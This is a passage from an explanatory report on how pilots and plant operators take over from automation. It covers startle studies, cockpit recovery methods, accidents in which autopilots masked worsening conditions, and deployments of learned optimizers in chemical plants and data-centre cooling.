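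Pilots responded to the numbers 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point of startle, after adjustment for differences between pilots and scenarios. This effect is small, adding up to about a fifth of a second from the bottom of the scale to the top. Surprise was not significantly associated with speed, and neither reaction was significantly associated with accuracy. Handling an engine failure slowed responses by about a quarter of a second compared with a normal take-off, on top of any effect of startle, and also reduced the number of correct answers. Controlling an awkward aircraft by hand therefore seems to use up more attention than startle does.

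Response times support the same conclusion. Responses slowed sharply just after every event. They recovered quickly after the lightning and the blank display, which required no unusual flying, but stayed slow for the full 28 seconds measured when pilots had to correct the aircraft's path. A continuous false stall warning also had a lasting effect, although the aircraft was flying normally. More experienced pilots slowed less on the number task.

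This result does not contradict the stall experiment. Landman and colleagues measured whether surprised pilots carried out a drill correctly, while Chen and colleagues measured how quickly pilots could do a second task at the same time. A pilot can respond to numbers promptly and still misunderstand what the aircraft is doing. Chen and colleagues suggest that their surprising events may have been so easy to explain that they required little reframing. On average, pilots responded more slowly in the more surprising scenarios, but with only eight scenarios, the researchers could not separate the effect of surprise from other differences, such as the need for manual control.

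The direction of cause is also uncertain. Pilots rated their startle after flying the scenario, so those who had struggled might have remembered being more startled.

### What a simulator can show

All these experiments tested small numbers of pilots, who knew they were in a simulator and could not be hurt. Chen and colleagues think that real emergencies would startle pilots more. If so, startle does more harm in real emergencies than in simulators. Pilots in an experiment also expect something to go wrong, which makes them harder to surprise than a crew five hours into an uneventful flight. Landman and her colleagues needed an elaborate deception to get around this.

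The choice of tasks limits how well these results apply to a takeover more than the sample sizes do. In both the stall and number experiments, pilots were already steering by hand when the event occurred, so neither tested how well someone takes over from an autopilot. The stall experiment tested a drill that pilots had rehearsed less than an hour before, whereas the crew of Air France 447 first had to work out which drill applied. The experiments show that unexpected events disrupt even familiar responses, but they provide much less evidence about how surprised people diagnose an unfamiliar fault. None of the experiments measured startle in a plant's control room.

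### Practice that pilots cannot predict

If surprise makes pilots fail to apply a drill they have learned, one remedy is to train them without telling them which failure to expect. Landman and her colleagues tested this with 20 airline pilots in two groups of ten. All spent about half an hour learning to control a light twin-engine aircraft with one engine failed or the rudder stuck. The first group practised the failures in mixed order, with different timing, sides and winds, and did not know which failure to expect. The second group knew what would happen and how to respond, and repeated each exercise under the same conditions.

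Both groups then faced a new problem. The right engine lost power during take-off, and later the rudder became much less effective. Unequal thrust tends to turn and roll an aircraft towards the weaker engine. The control surfaces can prevent this only if air flows over them fast enough, which on this aircraft required about 80 knots with one engine at full power. A pilot who slows down to land and then adds power on the good engine can therefore lose control. The solution was to approach fast, or to use little power and descend more steeply.

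Nine of the ten pilots whose practice had been unpredictable landed on the runway, compared with two of the other ten. Four in the second group lost control in the air. At 80 knots, the first group had the working engine at 19% of full throttle on average, and the second had it at 56%. Three pilots in the second group added power when the aircraft stopped responding to roll commands, which made things worse.

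The difference is large for such a small study, but it may not reflect a general improvement in handling surprise. The same pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that gradually showed too low a speed. The groups did not differ significantly in how long they took to identify the fault or in how well they said they understood it. The researchers included this test mainly to check that the groups were equally capable, but it also suggests that varied practice taught the first group how uneven thrust behaves rather than how to handle unexpected events in general. The pilots were tested shortly after the practice, so the advantage might be smaller months later. The first group's practice included both surprise and varied conditions, so the study cannot separate their effects.

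### A checklist for startled pilots

Airlines cannot rehearse every failure, so some teach pilots a short routine to steady themselves after any unexpected event. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested one with four steps and the mnemonic COOL:

1. **Calm down:** take a deep breath, sit upright and relax the shoulders and hands.
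2. **Observe:** call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
3. **Outline:** suggest what the problem is, or describe the aircraft's behaviour if the cause is unclear.
4. **Lead:** state a plan and carry it out.

Older decision checklists start by diagnosing the problem, which a startled pilot may be unable to do. COOL delays diagnosis until the pilot has calmed down and looked around. The researchers told pilots to use it only after dealing with any immediate threat to the flight path.

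Twelve line pilots learned the checklist and practised scenarios with it, while another twelve practised the same scenarios without it. All 24 then flew four new scenarios, including one in which the flaps extended on only one side and the shifting-cargo scenario that Chen and colleagues later reused. The researchers had defined in advance what counted as a good immediate response, a correct diagnosis and a sensible later decision, such as leaving the flaps alone or allowing a longer final approach.

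Pilots with the checklist made better decisions, meeting on average 60% of the decision criteria against 34% for the others. But their immediate responses were worse, at 55% against 78%. Correct diagnosis was 50% in both groups. All the pilots had agreed beforehand that flying the aircraft came first, but in the cargo scenario, five of the eight whose recordings survived began calling out readings before they had recovered from the steep pitch-up. One took a deep breath and then reported his pitch and altitude while the aircraft was still stalling.

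The checklist's designers had expected it to reduce anxiety and help pilots identify the fault, but it did neither. It may have improved decisions by prompting pilots to think about the rest of the flight. Announcing a plan to the experimenters might have had a similar effect. Pilots typically rated the checklist's usefulness 4 out of 5, but only 3 in the cargo scenario, where using it too early did the most harm. Some said it was too long to use when they were really startled.

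Pilots rated an earlier method, described in a 2018 report by the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), 8.3 out of 10. But they had been asked to carry out the procedure properly, not to make good decisions, so the score does not show that the method improved their flying. In another evaluation, an airline taught crews to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot. Very few used the method in the simulator scenario that followed, and they gave it low ratings. Landman thinks a short explanation and too little practice may be partly to blame.

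### The Reset method on airline flights

One large European airline has taught its pilots a version of the EASA method, called Reset, for several years. The pilot announces a reset, pushes back into the seat, breathes in deeply and out slowly, tenses and relaxes the muscles, and asks how the other pilot is. The crew then call out everything they observe before drawing any conclusions. The airline instructs pilots to use Reset after they have protected themselves, for example with an oxygen mask, and have the flight path under control. That order makes sense given the results for COOL.

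In *Airline Pilots’ Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten of the airline's pilots, seven of them instructors. All were positive about the method, and some described how it had helped. One crew noticed a warning light they had missed. Another pilot asked a colleague how he was and learned that the colleague was badly startled and blamed himself for the event. Few pilots carried out all five steps. They valued the breathing and the check on their colleague most, and rarely used the muscle exercise.

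The main obstacle to using the method was an urge to act at once. The more stress pilots are under, the more useful the method would be and the harder it is to start, which the researchers call the startle paradox. Other pilots did not want to admit they were startled, or did not realise it. Checking on a colleague helps because one pilot may notice signs of startle that the other misses.

The interviewees saw little benefit in using the Reset method for automation surprises. One estimated that in 90% of these cases, pilots are fully aware of what is happening but had expected something else. The method also would not help a crew like Asiana 214's, because pilots who do not know anything is wrong have no reason to begin a reset.

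A larger survey at the same airline later drew replies from 239 pilots (Blundell, van Rooij and colleagues, 2024). Ninety-one per cent had been startled or surprised in flight, 87% felt better prepared for such events, and 39% had used the method in a real one. No pilot reported a negative effect.

These figures show that many pilots accept the method and that a good number remember it when they need it, but not that it makes flights safer. The survey did not compare these pilots with others who had not learned Reset, and pilots judge their own performance poorly when startle is strongest. In the COOL experiment, pilots thought the checklist useful even though it had worsened their first responses. One of the researchers, van Rooij, had also helped write the report on the method from which the airline adapted Reset. Vlaskamp and colleagues wrote that such methods had improved decisions in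 simulator tests. They cited the EASA report and the COOL study, but only the COOL study measured decisions independently of how well pilots carried out the procedure.

### Which manual skills fade

Even pilots who stay calm need the skills to fly manually. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual scenarios in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next on the route, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on did worse on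 these tasks.

However, physical skills can also decline. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two studies are compatible if pilots can lose precision and still fly safely. Both tested pilots who knew they were about to fly by hand, so neither shows how much skill remains in the first seconds after an unexpected autopilot disconnect.

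For a takeover like the one on Air France 447, the loss of thinking skills is the more serious problem. Hand-flying normal approaches would maintain pilots' precision but give them little practice in recognising a failed instrument.

### What regulators require

Chen and colleagues note that regulators in Europe and the United States have added startle and surprise to their framework for upset prevention and recovery training. This training teaches pilots to avoid stalls and extreme attitudes and to recover from them. Since March 2019, the FAA has required airlines to have pilots practice flying by hand in simulators at low speed, with unreliable airspeed, and on instrument departures and arrivals. Pilots must also practice recovering from full stalls and other upsets.

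Pilots can take a course on startle and surprise without experiencing either. Vlaskamp and colleagues found that instructors usually explain upset exercises in advance because they want the recovery to become automatic. That is reasonable while a pilot is learning the manoeuvre, but it removes the surprise that disrupted the same manoeuvre in the stall experiment. Instructors could teach the recovery with full warning first, then repeat it without warning in a later session. ICAO's 2013 training manual recommends varying the type and timing of events.

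Airlines still need to find out whether the gains last. Landman recommended testing the successful methods first in airline training simulators and then against records of real flights. The Reset surveys collected pilots' opinions from real operations but did not compare how crews flew before and after learning the method.

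## What happens when automation hides a worsening condition and then hands over?

When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, the aircraft was close to the state its crew had chosen. In four other accidents, the aircraft was already in trouble when the pilots took over, and they did not know how serious the trouble was. These four cases are the closest to an operator taking over from an optimizer, because the pilots inherited a condition they had not chosen.

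### An engine failure that the autopilot countered

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outermost right engine failed to respond to a thrust increase. About a minute and a half later, the engine flamed out. Three engines could not keep the aircraft at that height, since its three-engine cruising altitude was 37,000 feet, according to the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986). The automation held 41,000 feet, as the crew had instructed, and the aircraft slowed down.

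The uneven thrust also tended to turn and roll the aircraft to the right. Pilots are trained to counter this with the rudder, but this autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers, the wing surfaces that control roll. It turned the control wheel left, up to a limit of about 23 degrees. The flight recorder stored the wheel position and the bank angle.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
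| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | About 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | Level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right; captain disconnects the autopilot |

For the first 73 seconds in the table, the wheel turned steadily while the bank changed by about one degree. The heading changed by only about 4 degrees in nearly three minutes. Apart from the falling airspeed, only the wheel showed that the aircraft was getting harder to control, and the captain had no reason to look at it because he was not holding it. After the wheel reached its limit, the aircraft rolled slowly, then quickly.

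The captain was watching the airspeed and didn't realise how far the aircraft had banked when he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. Within about four seconds the wheel returned to centre, which removed the correction the autopilot had been making. The aircraft then entered cloud, and both pilots thought their attitude displays had failed. The aircraft rolled over, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and fell more than 30,000 feet before the captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, where he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

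The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It found that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and argued that if he had flown by hand from the start, he would have had to make the growing correction himself and would probably have noticed it. That is plausible, but flying by hand would also have taken attention he needed for the failed engine.

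Boeing's training manual described a better sequence, in which the pilot adds thrust, trims the rudder until the control wheel is roughly centred, and only then disconnects the autopilot. The pilot can tell from the wheel how much rudder the aircraft needs, and takes over an aircraft that is close to balance. The captain had more than three minutes to do this.

### Why a steady reading can hide a fault

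The same thing can happen wherever a controller holds a measured variable at a target. Suppose the variable is y = Gu + d, where u is the position of the actuator (the valve, wheel or motor that the controller moves), G is the effect of each unit of movement, and d is the combined effect of everything else. If the controller keeps y at a target r, then u = (r − d)/G. When d drifts or the actuator becomes less effective, y stays the same and u moves, so the warning is in the actuator position. Once u reaches its limit, any further change in d shows up in y.

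Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against the changes that would reveal it, so that the trend becomes visible only when it is beyond control. She concluded that automatic systems should also monitor for unusual movements in the variables, and that they should fail obviously. People tend to get gradually worse as a task becomes too much for them, and writers on automation had listed this as a human strength. Bainbridge thought it a bad quality in a machine, because a supervisor cannot easily see a gradual failure.

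Woods called this pattern decompensation, a term doctors use for a failing heart. In the first phase, automation compensates for a growing disturbance and the symptoms stay small. In the second, it runs out of capacity and control collapses quickly. He argued that a supervisor needs to know how close the automation is to its limit, because the symptoms alone understate the problem. China Airlines 006 fits this account closely. The bank angle stayed within about a degree for over a minute while the control wheel approached its limit, then changed by 67 degrees in the next 67 seconds.

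Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously has a drawback. An autopilot that disconnects at the first sign of trouble gives up useful capacity and may startle the crew, but one that continues silently may hand over an aircraft that is almost out of control. A better design would keep compensating while clearly showing how much capacity it has left.

### A glidepath held at the cost of airspeed

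On Turkish Airlines 1951, the automation kept the aircraft on its flight path while the speed fell. The Boeing 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 with a faulty left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground and was reading −8 feet. Because of this reading, the autothrottle closed the thrust levers at about 2,000 feet, in a mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing. The autopilot used the other altimeter, which worked, and kept following the glidepath. With the engines at idle, it could do this only by raising the nose, and it trimmed the stabilizer nose-up to match.

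The crew had joined the glidepath from above and needed to lose height, so idle thrust looked right at first. According to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport* (2010), the speed fell below the selected 144 knots at about 750 feet. Twenty-four seconds later, at 460 feet and 107 knots, the control columns began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. During those 24 seconds, the two pilots and a third pilot, who was there to observe, were completing the landing checklist.

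The takeover also went badly. The first officer apparently started to push the thrust levers forward, but they were only about halfway when the captain took control, and the autothrottle, still on, pulled them back to idle. One of the pilots disconnected it, but no one applied full thrust until nine seconds after the warning began. Meanwhile, the autopilot was still raising the nose to follow the glidepath. The aircraft stalled at 400 to 450 feet, during the autopilot's last two seconds in control. According to Boeing's flight tests, recovery from a stall takes 500 to 800 feet. Nine people died, including all three pilots.

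The captain therefore took over an aircraft that had stalled, with its engines at idle and its tail stabilizer trimmed nose-up. The trim could have seriously hampered recovery. A 737's engines hang below the wings, so full thrust pushes the nose up, and a stabilizer trimmed the same way leaves the pilot less ability to push it down. The Dutch Safety Board criticised Boeing's stall recovery procedure for not explaining the need to trim nose-down. British investigators had reached the same conclusion after a 737 stalled while climbing away from an approach to Bournemouth in 2007.

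On this flight, however, trim mattered less than thrust. In simulator tests, pilots recovered the aircraft without first retrimming it if they started within about five seconds of the stall warning. The crew could also see the airspeed throughout, along with other signs that it was too low, so the automation hid the problem less completely than it had on China Airlines 006. Staying on the glidepath probably still reassured the crew, since that is most of what an approach requires.

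The aircraft's two radio altimeters had already disagreed on 148 of its last 1,143 flights. In 2008 the airline's flight safety department received 550 reports from crews, none about radio altimeters. As with the blocked probes before Air France 447, the flights continued safely, so nobody had a strong reason to investigate.

### Trim left behind after a flight test

All seven people aboard XL Airways 888T died when the Airbus A320 crashed off Perpignan, in southern France, on 27 November 2008. According to the BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, the crew were checking the aircraft's systems before returning it to its owner at the end of a lease. AIN's *A320 accident crew did not notice jammed AOA probes* (2010) reports that technicians had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the angle-of-attack sensors, and that water entered two of them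 and froze at altitude. Those two sensors stopped moving at 32,000 feet, and the crew did not notice.

At about 3,000 feet, the pilots deliberately slowed down to check that the flight control computers would prevent a stall. Two sensors were stuck, so the computers could not detect the rising angle of attack and this protection did not work. As the aircraft slowed, the computers trimmed the stabilizer nose-up, as they normally do. When the stall warning sounded, the captain applied full thrust. The computers then changed to a control law that does not trim automatically and displayed a message to trim by hand, but the pilots did not. The thrust and the stabilizer both pushed the nose up, and the crew lost control.

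Here the automation was making a routine adjustment for slow flight, not compensating for a growing fault, and it stopped adjusting just when the pilots needed the opposite adjustment. As on Air France 447, the sidestick gave the pilots no feel for where the stabilizer was. The crew also chose to test a protection so close to the ground that they had very little height in which to discover the problem.

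### Ice that the crew could not feel

American Eagle 4184, an ATR 72 turboprop, circled in icing conditions on 31 October 1994 while it waited to approach Chicago. Rubber strips along the front of its wings inflated to break off ice, but ice formed behind them. According to *AT73, en-route, Roselawn IN USA, 1994*, the crew did not know that the conditions were worse than the aircraft was certified for.

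The aircraft was descending with the autopilot on when the crew retracted the flaps. The airflow separated from the wing ahead of the ailerons, and the ailerons moved without any command. The autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled rapidly. All 68 people on board died. The NTSB calculated that when the ailerons began to move, a pilot needed 60 pounds of force on the control wheel to keep the wings level (*In-Flight Icing Encounter and Loss of Control*, 1996).

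This case is weaker evidence for hidden compensation than China Airlines 006. The wing's condition had been worsening while the autopilot flew, but the ailerons moved abruptly, so a display of the autopilot's effort might have given little warning. A pilot flying by hand might have felt the controls change, but it is uncertain how early. In 1996 the FAA prohibited pilots of many similar aircraft from using the autopilot in severe icing, because the autopilot can mask changes in handling.

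Investigators disagreed about responsibility. The aviation journalist Warwick reported that the NTSB largely exonerated the crew and argued that an explicit flight manual warning about sudden autopilot disconnection and aileron movement could have prevented the accident. The BEA, representing France, where ATR built the aircraft, said the crew had failed to follow manuals, federal rules and company policies. Both agencies agreed that five earlier incidents with the related ATR 42 had also occurred in icing beyond the certified limits.

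### A cooler that slowly becomes blocked

In a plant, hidden compensation can develop over months. Suppose a heat exchanger uses water at 20°C to cool a process stream to 80°C, and a controller opens the water valve when the stream's temperature rises. Over nine months, deposits build up inside the exchanger (fouling), and the controller keeps the stream at 80°C by gradually opening the valve from 50% to 95%. The valve moves about a sixth of a percentage point a day, too little for anyone to notice on one shift.

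To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the valve opening needed is proportional to the load, meaning the heat that the exchanger must remove.

| | Clean exchanger | Fouled exchanger |
|---|---|---|
| Valve opening at today's load | 50% | 95% |
| Opening needed if the load rises by 10% | 55% | 104.5% |
| Largest load that the valve can handle | 200% of today's | About 105% of today's |

A 10% rise in load would be routine with a clean exchanger. With the fouled one, the fully open valve can remove only about 105 of every 110 units of heat, so the temperature rises. If heat removal grows with the temperature difference between the stream and the water, the stream settles at about 83°C. In a chemical reactor that produces more heat as it warms up, the temperature may not settle.

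A real plant would probably have less margin than this. Most valves and exchangers give diminishing returns, so the last 5% of opening may add very little cooling. An operator who sees a normal temperature and a valve with some travel left could easily overestimate how much more load the plant can take.

### A smooth handover of a bad state

Engineers usually design controllers for "bumpless transfer", meaning that a valve does not jump when an operator switches between automatic and manual. Suppose the valve on this loop is at 95% in automatic, and the last person to use manual left it at 40%. Without bumpless transfer, switching to manual would move the valve to 40% and remove most of the cooling. With it, the manual output continuously follows the automatic output, so the valve starts at 95%. When the operator switches back, the controller adjusts its internal calculation so that its first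 output matches the operator's last one.

Bumpless transfer is useful because it prevents a sudden jump in the output that could upset a steadily running plant. But it only matches the output, and neither changes the plant's state nor shows it to the operator. At takeover, the temperature is 80°C and nothing moves, but the fouled exchanger has almost no spare capacity.

The plant is also more vulnerable after the handover because the valve no longer responds to the temperature. If the load now rises by 10% and the operator leaves the valve at 95%, the stream settles at about 86°C instead of 83°C. The operator may do worse by relying on experience with the clean exchanger. A 55% opening was right for the higher load when the exchanger was clean, but now that it is fouled, the same opening would provide little more than half the cooling required.

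Thrust lock on Air France 447 was a bumpless transfer of this kind. It kept the engines at the autothrust's last setting, which was too low for level flight. On China Airlines 006 the transfer was not bumpless, because the wheel returned to centre when the captain disconnected the autopilot. If the wheel had stayed where it was, he would have kept the autopilot's correction but still taken over an aircraft banked at 64 degrees.

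### Showing how much capacity is left

Operators could get earlier warning if their displays showed how much capacity the actuator has left. Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2020), in *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, call this reserve the capacity for maneuver, a term from research on how people keep complex systems going under strain. For a single actuator they calculate it as 1 − |u|/u_max, where u is its current position and u_max its limit. For the China Airlines wheel, this gives about 0.69 at 7 degrees, 0.13 at 20 degrees, and zero at the autopilot's limit, when the wings were still nearly level. For the cooling valve, the figure falls from 0.5 to 0.05 while the temperature stays constant.

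Eraslan and colleagues argue that autopilots that disengage when they become ineffective can hand over control at the worst possible time. They tested two alternatives in simulations with an airline pilot and several university students. In one, the pilot monitored the unused control capacity and took over when it ran low. In the other, the autopilot kept flying and adjusted using the pilot's estimates, including how far to relax its performance target to preserve some of that capacity. Both alternatives improved control and left more capacity unused. But there were few participants, and the researchers had trained them to watch for this problem, so the results do not show whether a pilot ten hours into a flight would notice the capacity shrinking.

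A plant could use an alarm instead of relying on someone to notice. A simple alarm on valve position would help, but it would also sound during busy periods, on hot days when the cooling water is warm, or when an optimizer deliberately runs the valve near its limit. An alarm that compares the valve's opening with the opening expected at the current load would identify fouling more precisely. If the alarm in the example sounded when the valve was 65% open at a load that used to need 50%, the exchanger could still handle about 154% of today's load, and the operators would have months to plan a cleaning.

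An operator who finds the valve at 95% can also use the same sequence as Boeing's engine-failure procedure. They can reduce the load or bring a spare exchanger into service while the controller is still running, wait for the valve to return to its middle range, and only then switch to manual.

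## What does a plant operator inherit from a learned optimizer?

Deposits in the fouled cooler had left its operator with almost no spare cooling. An optimizer can leave an operator with just as little margin in a plant that has no faults, because the most profitable operating point is usually at the plant's limits.

### A column with no room to spare

Distillation separates a mixture by boiling it in a tall column, where vapour rises and liquid trickles down. Operators send part of the condensed top product back into the column as reflux, which improves the separation. Let x be the feed and y the reflux, in tonnes an hour, and suppose that profit is x − 0.2y, because feed earns money and boiling the reflux again uses energy. If x + y exceeds 150, the column floods, meaning that the vapour holds up the liquid and the separation collapses. If y falls below 0.4x, the product fails its quality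 specification.

The operators usually run the column at x = 90 and y = 45. An optimizer starting from there would raise the feed until the column reached the flooding limit at x = 105. Beyond that, each extra tonne of feed requires a tonne less reflux. This is still profitable, so the optimizer would keep raising feed and cutting reflux until it reached the quality limit too. At that point x + y = 150 and y = 0.4x, so 1.4x = 150 and x is about 107.

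| | Operators' usual point | Optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Feed, x | 90 | 107.1 |
| Reflux, y | 45 | 42.9 |
| Profit, x − 0.2y | 81 | 98.6 |
| Room before flooding, 150 − x − y | 15 | 0 |
| Room before the product fails, y − 0.4x | 9 | 0 |

Running at the optimum earns 22% more, but an operator who takes over there has only one safe move, which is to cut the feed. Raising the reflux floods the column, lowering it spoils the product, and raising the feed does both. Cutting the feed by 10 tonnes leaves 10 tonnes of room before flooding and 4 tonnes of spare reflux.

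Suppose the feed becomes harder to separate, so that the column needs y to be at least 0.45x. At the usual point it needs 40.5 tonnes of reflux and has 45, so the operator doesn't need to do anything. At the optimum it needs about 48 and has 43. An operator with years of experience around the usual point would naturally add reflux, but adding the missing 5 tonnes floods the column. Even returning to the usual point is safe only if the operator cuts the feed before raising the reflux to 45. Otherwise the total passes 150.

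Engineers leave some margin in practice, so a real optimizer would stop slightly short of this corner. How close it can go depends on how steadily it holds the column. Boder, a control consultant, explains in *Switching off*, an article for The Chemical Engineer, that advanced control reduces the variation in key variables, which lets engineers move their average closer to a limit. He compares it to a car on cruise control at 69 miles per hour where the limit is 70. A driver who takes over at 69 and lets the speed vary by 3 miles per hour will break the limit, though the same variation would be safe at 65. A plant operator who takes over from an optimizer has the same problem, because the average was safe only while the optimizer kept the variation small.

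### What learning adds

Model predictive control can put a plant in the same difficult position. But it plans its moves ahead within explicit limits, so a display can show an operator which limits are active and which moves come next. Many learned controllers instead use a function fitted during training to turn current measurements directly into an action. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that such an action gives no information about future decisions, and that the controller does not consider the plant's limits explicitly.

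On the invented column, the operator would see set points of 107 and 43 with no reason for them. They might guess that the optimizer was limited by flooding and overlook quality, and they could not safely find out by making small changes to the reflux. Engineers can reduce this problem by calculating the distance to each limit separately from the optimizer. This works for known, measurable limits such as flooding, which plants often detect from the pressure difference across the column.

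A learned controller can also make moves that no operator would. An operator usually changes one thing and waits to see the effect, while a controller can change several valves together every minute or more often. Predictive controllers do this too, but an engineer can trace their moves to a model and a list of limits. The explanation for a learned controller's moves may be spread over thousands of fitted parameters.

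A more serious difference appears when conditions move outside the training data. Suppose the column's optimizer was trained only on feeds that needed between 0.35 and 0.42 tonnes of reflux per tonne. If the requirement rises to 0.45, its training doesn't ensure that it will cut the feed. It may respond sensibly, carry on as before or make matters worse, and its outputs may show no more uncertainty in one case than in another. A predictive controller with an outdated model can also go wrong, but its calculation still includes the limits.

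These difficulties depend on the design. The 2025 paper itself proposes that the learning software adjust only the parameters of a fixed operating recipe and its single-loop controllers. An operator taking over from such a system would find familiar controllers with unfamiliar settings, which are easier to understand than an opaque set of valve positions. Some other learned systems do contain explicit limits, because they predict the results of possible actions and reject any that would break a limit.

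### Four years on a column at ENEOS

The best-documented learned controller in a chemical plant runs a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa, a supplier of control systems, developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Almost everything published about the project is the two companies' own account, and both have an interest in its success. Even the most useful article, Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, reports an ENEOS manager's talk at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference, and Yokogawa sponsored it.

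Conventional control and model predictive control had failed to hold the liquid level in this column steady while making full use of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. The companies trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. For the next six months it only made recommendations, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the control system. After that it moved the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks (automatic actions that block or stop unsafe operation) remained active, and operators could stop the controller and return to conventional operation.

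The model ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with no manual takeovers and no off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) later reported that the model kept the column stable for almost a year, through temperature swings of about 40°C, and used 40% less steam to maintain the level than operators had. The ENEOS manager said in 2026 that it had been in routine use for more than four years without causing problems.

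According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could remain in use after the company modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. But Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that began running in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Perhaps the old version would also have worked, or the two accounts concern different shutdowns. Either way, the four years of service are stronger evidence that a controller works when engineers keep refining it than that a model trained once keeps working after its plant changes.

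The trial ran for 35 days without a manual takeover, so it provides no evidence of how a takeover would go, but operators did consider one. In the customer story, a member of the production team recalls several phone calls during the trial from operators asking whether they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. None of them can have stopped it, and the interview does not explain what persuaded them to leave it running. Operators who call someone before stopping a controller may not feel free to stop it on their own judgement, and a trial that aims for an unbroken run can add to their reluctance.

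Operators who stop the AI presumably have to adjust these two valves themselves every 15 minutes or so. The companies describe stopping it as a return to normal operation of the plant's control system, but conventional control had never managed these valves. In 2022 the operators had plenty of practice at adjusting them. By 2026 some may not have done it for years, and newer colleagues may never have done it. The companies do not say in their accounts whether operators still practise.

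This column may be in a more forgiving state than the invented one. An optimizer that saves steam probably leaves the column with spare heating, which an operator who loses the level can use. An optimizer that maximizes throughput uses up the spare capacity. How much spare capacity an operator inherits therefore depends heavily on the optimizer's objective.

### Google's cooling and the deployments since

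Google went further in one respect, by making a conventional automatic system the fallback instead of the operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google's data centres moved from a system that only advised operators to one that controlled the cooling itself. Every five minutes, the software collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict the energy use and temperatures that different combinations of actions would produce. The software discards low-confidence actions and those that break limits set by the operators, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use. A local control system checks the choice against its own limits before carrying it out.

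Google reported that the automatic version's average energy savings rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. The advisory version had saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). The two figures may have different baselines, but Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google deliberately restricted the automatic version to a narrower range of operation, which reduced its savings. For the column, the equivalent would be giving up part of the extra profit to keep the plant away from the corner.

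The software still surprised the people supervising it. One operator said it had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. The change was a good one, but someone coming on shift might reasonably have suspected a fault on seeing such cold water.

Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the system leaves it automatically if the software breaks a limit. Either way, control passes smoothly to the site's existing control rules. The operator then has to supervise a conventional controller that starts from an unfamiliar state, which is much easier than moving the valves by hand.

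No public primary source establishes that Google's often-cited cooling controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, so *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as a reinforcement learning success. The distinction matters less to operators than to researchers, because the controller's behaviour came from training on data either way. The survey does accept two later experiments by DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane, on a mixed-use commercial building and a university campus. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% at the two sites. When the controller in these experiments found no safe action, it returned control to the building's existing operating sequence.

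The most ambitious recent deployment is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa announced in October 2025 that several coordinated agents were directly controlling the removal of acid gases from natural gas there (Gas Processing News, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, 2025). The agents use the same algorithm as the ENEOS column. OGN's *Aramco, Yokogawa deploy AI agents at gas plant* lists early results, again from the supplier, of 10–15% savings in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the acid gases, along with less manual intervention. Yokogawa defines its product more modestly than its headlines do, as an AI that can handle new situations "to a certain extent" (Control Global, *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents*).

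*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) also describes a learned controller run on a factory's energy system, with a fallback that takes over when a temperature leaves its permitted range and hands control back once the temperature returns. A design in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) always keeps a conventional controller running in parallel. That controller takes over if the learned one fails, outputs a set point outside the allowed range, or is overridden by an operator.

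Such installations are still unusual. *DEPLOY-RL* (2026) attributes this to the lack of an accepted way to certify a learned controller before it goes into service, and proposes a test that would send doubtful cases to a conventional or predictive controller.

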